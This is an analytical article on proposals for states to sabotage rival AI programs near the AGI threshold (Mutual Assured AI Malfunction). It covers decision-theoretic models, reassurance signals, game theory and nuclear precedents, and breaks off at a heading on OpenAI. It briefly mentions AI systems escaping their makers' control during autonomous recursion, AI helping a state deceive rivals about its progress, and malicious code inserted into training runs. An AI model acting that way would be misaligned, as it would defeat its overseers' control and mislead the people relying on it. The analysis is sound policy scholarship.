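# Reassurance against preventive sabotage of national AI programs near the AGI threshold

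## The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

Preventive sabotage of AI projects is a proposed national security policy in which a state would disrupt a rival's AI program, covertly or by open force, to stop the rival from gaining a capability the state fears. American strategists have debated the idea since early 2025, mostly with the United States and China in mind. Its best-known advocates present it as deterrence, arguing that fewer governments will seek dominance through AI if they all expect their rivals to sabotage the attempt.

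Such a threat depends on a judgment about how far the rival has progressed. A government that underestimates this progress may fail to stop the rival from reaching the feared capability, while an overestimate may lead it to attack a program still years from that capability, and perhaps start a war. Better information about the program might prevent that overestimate.

Strategists use several terms for the capability they fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, as Jacob Stokes defines it in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses a somewhat stricter definition, AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja define superintelligence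 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) as AI that vastly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

Unlike AGI and superintelligence, which are levels of ability, intelligence recursion is an activity. AI systems design their successors fully autonomously, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from research in which AI assists people. They regard recursion as the most plausible path to dominance, because a state that ran its research at machine speed might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. The threshold is the point at which a rival would consider an attack justified, whether it fears AGI, superintelligence or intelligence recursion.

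A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, while a preemptive attack responds to an attack the defender believes is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja often write of "preemption", but sabotaging an AI project is preventive even when superintelligence seems close, because the rival is still developing the capability and nobody has yet decided to use it.

Either state might prevent such an attack through what it says or does. Reassurance is evidence or behavior by the state developing AI that lowers a rival's fear of its program. Assurance is a promise by the threatening state not to attack if the other side meets its demands.

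### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, and the threat of this deters states from trying.

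One possibility is that a rival's project succeeds and its makers stay in control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. They worry less about any single weapon than about the state fielding new breakthroughs faster than others could respond. Peaceful intentions would do little to reassure rivals. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

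During a recursion, people would supervise very little of what the systems did, and the makers could lose control. An uncontrolled system would endanger the makers' allies as well as their enemies. Whether or not the makers keep control, other states face a threat to their survival, so the advocates of MAIM conclude that no capable state would wait for the outcome. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed from the week of the proposal's release, they imagine Beijing ahead of the American laboratories and close to superintelligence. They reason that Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers.

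Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as both a policy to refine and the situation AI powers are already in, and it requires no formal agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, that most laboratories guard their work poorly, and that protecting it all would slow a developer down in the race. They think states are also willing to interfere, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether AI projects are exposed, but they can only forecast whether governments would exploit that exposure to stop a rival's project.

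The means form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, followed by covert sabotage that degrades the training of an AI system. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers and supporting infrastructure, then physical attacks on the data centers, and finally wider hostilities that extend beyond AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make the ladder clear in advance, so that a rival hit by a mild step understands that the attacker objects and is willing to go further, and that there is still time to change course. They also hold that sabotage can deter even when the victim cannot tell who did it. These two points are in tension, because a warning is hard to act on when the victim does not know who sent it.

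The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. The resemblance is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while under MAIM the sabotage comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, and objects that MAIM reverses this logic by making a first strike the instrument of policy. Mistaken estimates are therefore more dangerous under MAIM, where an estimate of a rival's research progress triggers the sabotage, than they were during the Cold War, when an inflated estimate of the other side's laboratories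 did not by itself call for an attack.

The advocates do not pretend that this condition is safe if states leave it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja go as far as to call escalation unavoidable among rational states that take no cooperative measures. They therefore recommend that governments:

- agree on what the rungs of the escalation ladder are, and tie the disruption of AI projects to concrete national security interests;
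- hold multilateral talks to clarify redlines, meaning thresholds that a state has announced with a consequence attached, and revise them as the technology changes (intelligence recursion is the redline they put forward first);
- avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, a restraint with a precedent in the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses;
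- introduce transparency and verification, which might include AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

The most basic version of the proposal needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sturdier versions to develop from it as verification gradually supplements espionage. They ask only that the arrangement last for some years, until states can move to one that is easier to verify.

Under this scheme, states need transparency to know when to attack, because they cannot enforce a redline at recursion without seeing whether a recursion has begun. Transparency also protects projects that pose no danger, because a government that can see a rival's data center serving ordinary customers has little reason to disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by miscalculation, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that hazard rather than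 MAIM in particular.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, arrive at a more demanding version of the same condition. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. They examine a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM, and their main concern is that it stays stable only while states can both see well into one another's projects and sabotage them. Security at those projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for foreign governments to observe and interfere. Barnett and Scher thought that visibility and vulnerability were both probably high in 2025, when frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. They rated the scenario's risk of war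 as high.

That band is risky for a program that is nowhere near the threshold, because the access that could let a rival confirm the program is harmless may also let the rival damage it.

### Whether governments think this way

MAIM is a proposal by strategists, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a doctrine of sabotaging foreign AI projects. Strategists disagree about whether either should. Mazarr, who doubts that the threat would be credible, wants the two countries to formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress and the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, favor a related strategy of resilience that they call AGI Rideout. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether the worst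 risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

The public record suggests that the United States does not yet have a national AI deterrence strategy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, recommends developing one and calls the lack of one "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The strategy it outlines would answer theft of American AI, or attacks on it, with measures such as sanctions. This is meant to protect American projects, and it leaves open what the United States would do about a foreign one.

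Stokes came much closer to MAIM in August 2026, when he urged officials to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. Wilkins (2026) reported the proposal for the technology site Futurism in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A hostile Chinese-language commentary, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), called the idea extremely reckless but granted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. The recommendation is weak evidence against the existence of a mature plan, because people do not usually propose an exercise to work out when and how to act if they believe officials have already decided. Classified plans may still exist. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND has run in which participants work through an AGI crisis with a simulated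 National Security Advisor.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and according to the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese State Council announced the same talks as an AI dialogue. The dialogue's name is therefore no evidence that either government is negotiating over superintelligence in the strategists' sense.

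The two leaders also agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That purpose is close to preventing false alarms, but officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions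 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These public accounts describe no way for one side to tell the other how far its programs are from a threshold. The closest measure they describe is a planned exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Mazarr doubts that the United States or China fears a sudden and decisive shift in power, writing that "neither side seems to be thinking this way". He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. For China he relies on reports about official perceptions, most of which agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the strongest model, and in which open models win influence abroad. His evidence on China is second-hand and concerns experts more than leaders. Mazarr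 adds that this lack of alarm could end if a single decisive threshold came into view.

Other observers of China disagree about how much Beijing prioritizes AGI. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that the leadership had not made it a national target. In February 2026, Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* contrasted technology leaders, who talk openly about AGI, with policymakers, who do not seem focused on a race to it. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, citing policy documents and the behavior of firms such as Alibaba. Stokes, writing later than the others, thinks AGI has become a higher priority for Beijing but does not think it guides Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's.

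Part of the disagreement may be over terminology. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Chinese and American developers mean different things by AGI, and a Chinese laboratory could be working on what Silicon Valley would recognize as a precursor to AGI without calling it that. An American analyst who searched Chinese documents for the term could therefore miss a real advance, or mistake a boast about AGI for a report of recursive self-improvement.

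MAIM also assumes that governments fear a rival will lose control of its AI, and the Chinese evidence for this is even thinner. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi's speech at the conference in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She found it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals. The belief that the first state to reach AGI wins seems better established in Washington. In The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, Barath Harithas of the think tank CSIS describes American planners who expect AGI to bring its first owner a "100-year dynasty". Planning to sabotage a competitor would start from that belief, though holding it does not amount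 to such planning.

So a false alarm could lead to sabotage even if no state has adopted sabotage as a doctrine. It would take a government that believes everything is at stake, ambiguous intelligence about a rival's data centers, and agencies that have already prepared the means to attack them. To reassure such a government, the rival has to reveal something about its program, which may also help the government choose what to attack and when. It remains an open question whether a program can show that it is far from the AGI threshold without making itself easier to attack.

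## How a state would decide whether to attack

A government that fears a rival's AI program has to compare two bad prospects. If it holds off, the rival may cross the threshold. If it attacks, it bears the cost for certain, and the rival may cross the threshold anyway. Four quantities describe the choice:

- p is the probability that the rival will soon cross the threshold if nobody interferes.
- L is the loss to the government if the rival does cross.
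- s is the probability that an attack would stop a rival that was about to cross.
- C is the cost of the attack, including any retaliation.

Holding off has an expected loss of pL. Attacking has an expected loss of C + p(1 − s)L, because the government pays C whatever happens and still suffers L if the rival was close and the attack fails. Attacking is the better choice when

p > C/(sL).

The fraction on the right is the probability of a crossing above which the government attacks. If L = 100, s = 0.5 and C = 10, in arbitrary units, this cutoff is 10/(0.5 × 100), or 0.20. At p = 0.25 the government would attack, because it would expect to lose 22.5 if it did and 25 if it didn't. An attack can therefore be rational by this rule even though three in four such attacks would hit a program that was not about to cross the threshold.

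No government has numbers this precise, and the rule assumes that a government must attack now or never. A government that could attack just as effectively next month would lose little by waiting, so its cutoff for attacking today would be higher. The rule is useful for showing which beliefs matter and whether each makes an attack more or less likely.

Its variables are close to those that political scientists use. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives a framework for judging when the race might lead to preventive war. RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025) quotes its four key variables in *Import AI 430*. The first two are the effectiveness and the cost of preventive strategies, which correspond to s and C. Another is the character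 of the expected shift in power, which covers both p and L. The last is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This belongs in L, because a stronger rival is worse for a government that expects to fight it.

A state that wants to avoid being attacked can try to change the same quantities. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, sorts its options into three strategies. Protecting AI facilities lowers s, and threatening retaliation raises C. Reassurance lowers p, or L if it is about how the state would use the technology. Mueller groups reassurance with rewards such as technology sharing, which make peace more attractive than an attack.

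### What a reassuring signal can do

Suppose the rival releases some evidence about its program. Programs far from the threshold produce this evidence 90% of the time, and programs near it only 20% of the time. If the government starts at p = 0.25, then out of 1,000 such programs, it expects 250 to be near and 750 to be far. The evidence appears for 50 of the near programs and 675 of the far ones. Only 50 of the 725 programs that produce the evidence are near, so p falls to about 0.07 when the government sees it. This is well below the cutoff of 0.20, so the government does not attack.

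Of the 275 programs for which the evidence does not appear, 200 are near, so p rises to 0.73. The evidence does not protect the other 75, which are far, and the government attacks them with more confidence than before. Across all 1,000 programs, mistaken attacks fall from 750 to 75, but the government leaves 50 near programs alone. Its expected loss falls from 22.5 to 17.75 per program. A would-be attacker therefore also gains from reliable information about its rival, and has some reason to help produce it.

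This depends on near programs usually being unable to produce the same evidence. If they could do so 67.5% of the time instead of 20%, p would fall only to 0.20 and the signal would barely protect anyone. A bare denial leaves p unchanged, because any program can issue one. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, expects deception to be a serious problem. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that a state close to superintelligence would have good reason to understate its progress, and advanced AI might help it do so convincingly.

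Arnold gives an example of each error a government could make. In the false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the missed breakthrough, they overlook a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

He gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also cause trouble, because a government may be unable to tell whether a rival's spies are monitoring its progress or stealing its secrets.

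Arnold's best evidence is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed far less infrastructure than American firms used for comparable models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. They had missed a breakthrough, though a modest one. Arnold offers no comparable real case of a false alarm about AI, so there is better evidence that governments underestimate AI programs than that they overestimate them. But a government that has just missed a breakthrough may become quicker to raise the alarm next time.

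### Wars of misinformation and wars over real shifts in power

Better information can prevent only some of these attacks. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the standard explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should be able to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree.

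One of his answers is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to break them. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still can, even if both sides know all the facts.

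An attack is of the first kind if the attacking government thinks an AI program is near the threshold when it is actually far away. Evidence of the program's true distance could prevent such an attack. If the program really is near, honest disclosure makes an attack more likely, because it might raise p from 0.25 to 0.9. To prevent an attack in that case, the developing state would have to lower L by convincing its rival that it would not exploit its new power.

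It is hard to see how a state could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage in AI to overthrow a rival government. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether Washington could make such a promise to China. Delaney suggests that the United States might write into its AI models' specifications that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. He also finds it difficult to imagine any promise that would still bind a country after it had become dominant, when the usual international pressures would no longer work on it.

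Dominance might still be less dangerous to others than they fear. Delaney distinguishes a state that could defeat any rival from one that could do so at negligible cost. If the United States were only the first kind, it might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from growth and sacrifice trade, and because a few surviving Chinese warheads could destroy American cities. That gives Beijing a reason to set L somewhat lower without relying on anyone's promises.

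The commitment problem also limits what a state can gain by proving that its program is far from AGI. The proof removes a rival's reason to attack now, but if the program keeps advancing, it will eventually get close, and the state will have no better way to promise restraint than it had before.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro are more hopeful in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that information can prevent war. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rivals would see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the investment is hard to see, the state may hope to complete it before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, and may attack without firm evidence that it is building anything.

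Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. The decision rule implies the same, since a higher s lowers the cutoff and lets a government act on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program.

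Their argument applies to AI to the extent that crossing the threshold is a choice. A government could decide not to start an intelligence recursion, so visibility might deter it. Ordinary commercial progress is harder to give up. If that progress gradually leads to the feared capability, the shift in power looks more like economic growth, which rivals can watch for years and still be unable to stop with threats.

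### When the rival reacts

The decision rule treats p as fixed, but the rival may speed up or hold back depending on how likely it thinks an attack is. Artyom Jelnov, Yair Tauman and Richard Zeckhauser study this interaction in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (2017). In their model, one country decides whether to build a bomb, and its enemy, relying on imperfect intelligence, decides whether to attack.

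A simple version of such a game can use the earlier numbers. An alarm, meaning the absence of the reassuring evidence, occurs for 80% of near programs and 10% of far ones. With a cutoff of 0.20, a government that begins with p below about 3% should not attack even after an alarm. If it begins above about 53%, it should attack even after seeing reassuring evidence. The evidence affects the decision only between these limits, where the government should attack if there is an alarm and hold off otherwise.

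False alarms also harm the attacker, because they weaken its deterrent. For example, if a rival faces an 80% chance of attack when it races for the threshold and a 10% chance when it holds back, restraint lowers its risk by 70 percentage points. If false alarms become so common that restrained programs are attacked 60% of the time, restraint lowers the risk by only 20 points, and the rival may decide that it might as well race.

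Suppose the rival would hold back if it were certain that every alarm would lead to an attack. The government would then come to expect restraint and stop believing alarms, and the rival would be tempted to race again. In equilibrium, the rival races about 3% of the time and the government attacks after some alarms but not all. An alarm then raises p to exactly 0.20, so four out of five attacks hit a program that was not racing. Most attacks are mistakes because deterrence works well enough that the rival rarely races.

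*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents one of RAND's game models of the AGI race itself. Two identical countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. AGI developed at the accelerated pace carries higher risks. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They can end up in a position where neither can slow down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together.

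Two assumptions limit what this model can show about preventive attack. Abraham and colleagues make B positive, because the slower country still benefits as AGI spreads. A government that expected to be dominated would assign B a strongly negative value. Both countries in the model also have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, so there are no false alarms that evidence about distance from AGI could correct.

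*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage directly. In its first model, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once, and both choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Some made-up payoffs show how this can happen. Each side receives 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, each side gains one point by sabotaging, so both do and get 1 each instead of 3.

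Neither side in that game has misjudged the other, so a better estimate of the rival's distance from the threshold would not change the result. Root finds that the outlook worsens when he adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes. It improves when he adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation. The pessimistic result follows from payoffs in which a government gains by sabotaging a harmless rival. If sabotage has serious drawbacks for the attacker and brings little gain unless the rival is near the threshold, the rival's distance from it does affect the decision.

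### Disputed values for the loss, the chance of success and the cost

Modest changes in L, s and C can completely change the case for attacking. The examples below use the same arbitrary units as before. The last two columns show whether the government would attack at its original estimate and after the reassuring signal.

| Case | L | s | C | Cutoff | Attack at p = 0.25? | Attack at p = 0.07? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
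| Base example | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Covert cyber sabotage | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Missile strikes | 100 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.57 | No | No |
| Government expects total domination | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Government expects to remain secure | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.67 | No | No |
| Dispersed, hardened data centers | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | No | No |
| Serious risk of nuclear escalation | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.20 | No | No |

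Sabotage that is easy to carry out and deny can be worthwhile even when the government thinks the rival is probably far from AGI. Evidence strong enough to prevent an open attack might therefore not prevent covert sabotage. If the cutoff is 1 or more, no estimate of the rival's progress, however alarming, would justify an attack.

#### How much a state would lose

The advocates of MAIM set L very high, partly because they think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon disagrees in his chapter for Perry World House. To escape mutual vulnerability, a state with AGI would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single blow or stop nearly every weapon from arriving. A single blow would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that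 nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The enemy could make this harder by using decoys, making random choices and cutting its command systems off from outside networks.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense is even less likely. Attackers can overwhelm missile defenses with decoys and maneuvering weapons, or avoid them by smuggling bombs into the country in advance. He also points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let its owner conquer or easily coerce a nuclear power.

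If he is right, L is smaller than MAIM's advocates suppose. C also stays high, because the victim of an attack would keep its nuclear weapons too. Both effects raise the cutoff.

Fearon also expects new weapons to arrive more slowly than Hendrycks and Khoja fear, because someone still has to build factories, set up production and train people or robots. Stokes, writing for CNAS, concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that its owner might sometimes fail to turn it into power at all.

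Fearon is unsure whether one side alone could gain the ability to disable an enemy's command and surveillance systems, which would greatly help its conventional forces for a while. He also takes no position on AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. This is a large gap, because loss of control is half of the case for MAIM and a secure nuclear arsenal offers little protection against it.

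Fearon is surely right, however, that if strategists treat any AGI ability that physics allows as a threat, the only rational course is to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once. In the decision rule, the cutoff approaches zero as L grows, and the reassuring signal described earlier stops working once L passes 290. A government that believes everything is at stake would need far better evidence to hold back than one that expects a serious but limited loss.

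As Mueller points out in the same Perry World House volume, how fast AI actually progresses and what AGI would really do affect stability less than what decision makers expect. Clark warns that government advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become prepare them for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

#### Whether an attack would work, and what it would cost

Whether a government could credibly threaten such an attack depends on the chance of success (s) and what the attacker would stand to lose (C). Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that an attacker could count on success, because the victim could rebuild data centers, move the training of a model elsewhere or spread it over many sites. They also think the attacker's losses could be extreme. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently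 damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

In his later essay, Delaney also sets out the counterarguments. He points out that large data centers are exposed, and that an attacker might insert malicious code into a rival's training runs, or merely claim to have, and leave the rival afraid to use its models for military purposes. An attacker could also start low on the escalation ladder and make its threats credible step by step.

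Recent events show that open drone attacks can disable data centers. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The case is a poor guide to C because the two countries were already at war. It also does not show that losing data centers would stop an AI program for long.

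Arnold fears that each government might also attack because it thinks the other is about to, which would make waiting riskier and lower the cutoff. Striking first would make sense if it protected the attacker. But according to a reply in defense of MAIM, printed below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally prevent the rival from sabotaging one's own. Destroying data centers would not disarm a country's hackers or missile forces. The spiral Arnold describes is plausible only if the AI systems in those data centers would carry out the rival's attack.

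Even a credible threat might fail to deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having an enemy destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival could threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so the developing state could keep its program by using safer ones. A state that kept using the risky methods and hardened its program against sabotage would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer as long as the safer methods can still achieve what the state wants. It also requires both sides to agree on which methods are forbidden, and they may not.

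Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the bid for dominance and consider the threat self-defense. They expect other governments to come to agree, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. If they are right, the diplomatic part of C will fall as alarm about superintelligence spreads, and governments will need less evidence before they attack.

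A state that fears attack can reduce its rivals' incentive to strike by making its program harder to stop. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. These would also serve the resilience strategy that *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes. With a low enough s, a program is safe from attack even if its rivals badly misjudge its progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe a riskier version, in which the United States would also promise massive retaliation and obscure the state of its AI development. Concealment may leave an attacker unsure where to strike, but a state that hides its progress gives up the chance to correct a rival's false alarm.

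### How likely states are to attack

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They judged such a war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM mostly concerns the second case, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader before it gains a monopoly. In their view, the danger is greater later, when one state has AGI and others are about to catch up, so a state that is behind also has reason to be careful about what it reveals.

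According to a passage that Clark quotes, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind can hope to catch up and have less reason to fight.

Delaney's estimates look much more alarming. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The first two estimates imply a 42% chance of damaging sabotage, and all three imply about a 25% chance of the whole sequence.

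The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, because Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, while Delaney's definition also covers cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut cables. Delaney concentrates on a race in which the United States is ahead, and his percentages are personal judgments. Together, the two works suggest that covert sabotage is much more likely than open war, which fits the low cutoff for cheap attacks.

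The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, or if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. These factors mainly affect L, how much a government would fear a rival that had the weapon. A country with a history of hostility toward a rival can therefore be at risk of attack even when its program is far from success.

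Most of the countries in that record could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both could. The record therefore probably overstates the risk of open strikes between them.

Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows why it is so hard to judge whether an attack will work. France had supplied the reactor to Iraq, and international inspectors had access to it, but Israel's government was not reassured. The bombing was a complete military success. However, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that it set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but Iraq kept working at sites Israel could not see, and ten years later it was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

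## Disagreement over where the threshold lies

A developer and a rival government could agree on every fact about an AI program and still disagree about whether it is close to the threshold, because the threshold has no fixed definition. Israel and Iraq disagreed about what the Osirak reactor was for, but both knew what a nuclear bomb was. With AI, a developer that says it is years away may mean years from a machine that can match people at every kind of thinking, while the rival government worries about one that can break into its power grid.

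Strategists and AI companies mostly have one of four thresholds in mind. The most familiar is AI that broadly matches human cognition, roughly what most people mean by AGI. Another is the automation of AI research, which is called intelligence recursion when it is complete. A government might also fear a specific dangerous capability, such as the expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Or it might care only about a decisive lead, meaning one state is so far ahead that its rivals can neither resist it nor catch up.

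| Threshold | Who would see the crossing first | How early | How someone could dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad human-level cognition | The developer, then anyone who uses the model | Outsiders see it after release | Choose another definition or test |
| Automated AI research | The developer, from its own records | Outsiders may notice only when progress speeds up | Point to the people who still take part |
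| Specified dangerous capability | The developer's testers | Before release, if they look for it | Question the test, or argue that safeguards contain the danger |
| Decisive lead | Whoever can compare both programs | Perhaps not until the leader uses its advantage | Question the rival's weakness, or what "decisive" means |

A decisive lead differs from the other thresholds because a program can reach it without making any progress, if its rivals suffer setbacks. The developer also can't prove that its program is far from a decisive lead just by opening its own laboratory to inspection, because much of the evidence is in its rivals' laboratories.

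Even if the two sides agreed on a threshold, they would have no unit for measuring how far a program is from it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, which stands for the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can usually rank two models, but the paper points out that a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A model that scores 80% is therefore not necessarily four fifths of the way to the threshold. This is one reason to express distance as time.

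### OpenAI's program in late 2026

OpenAI has published detailed figures about its own progress, so its program is a useful one on which to try the four thresholds.

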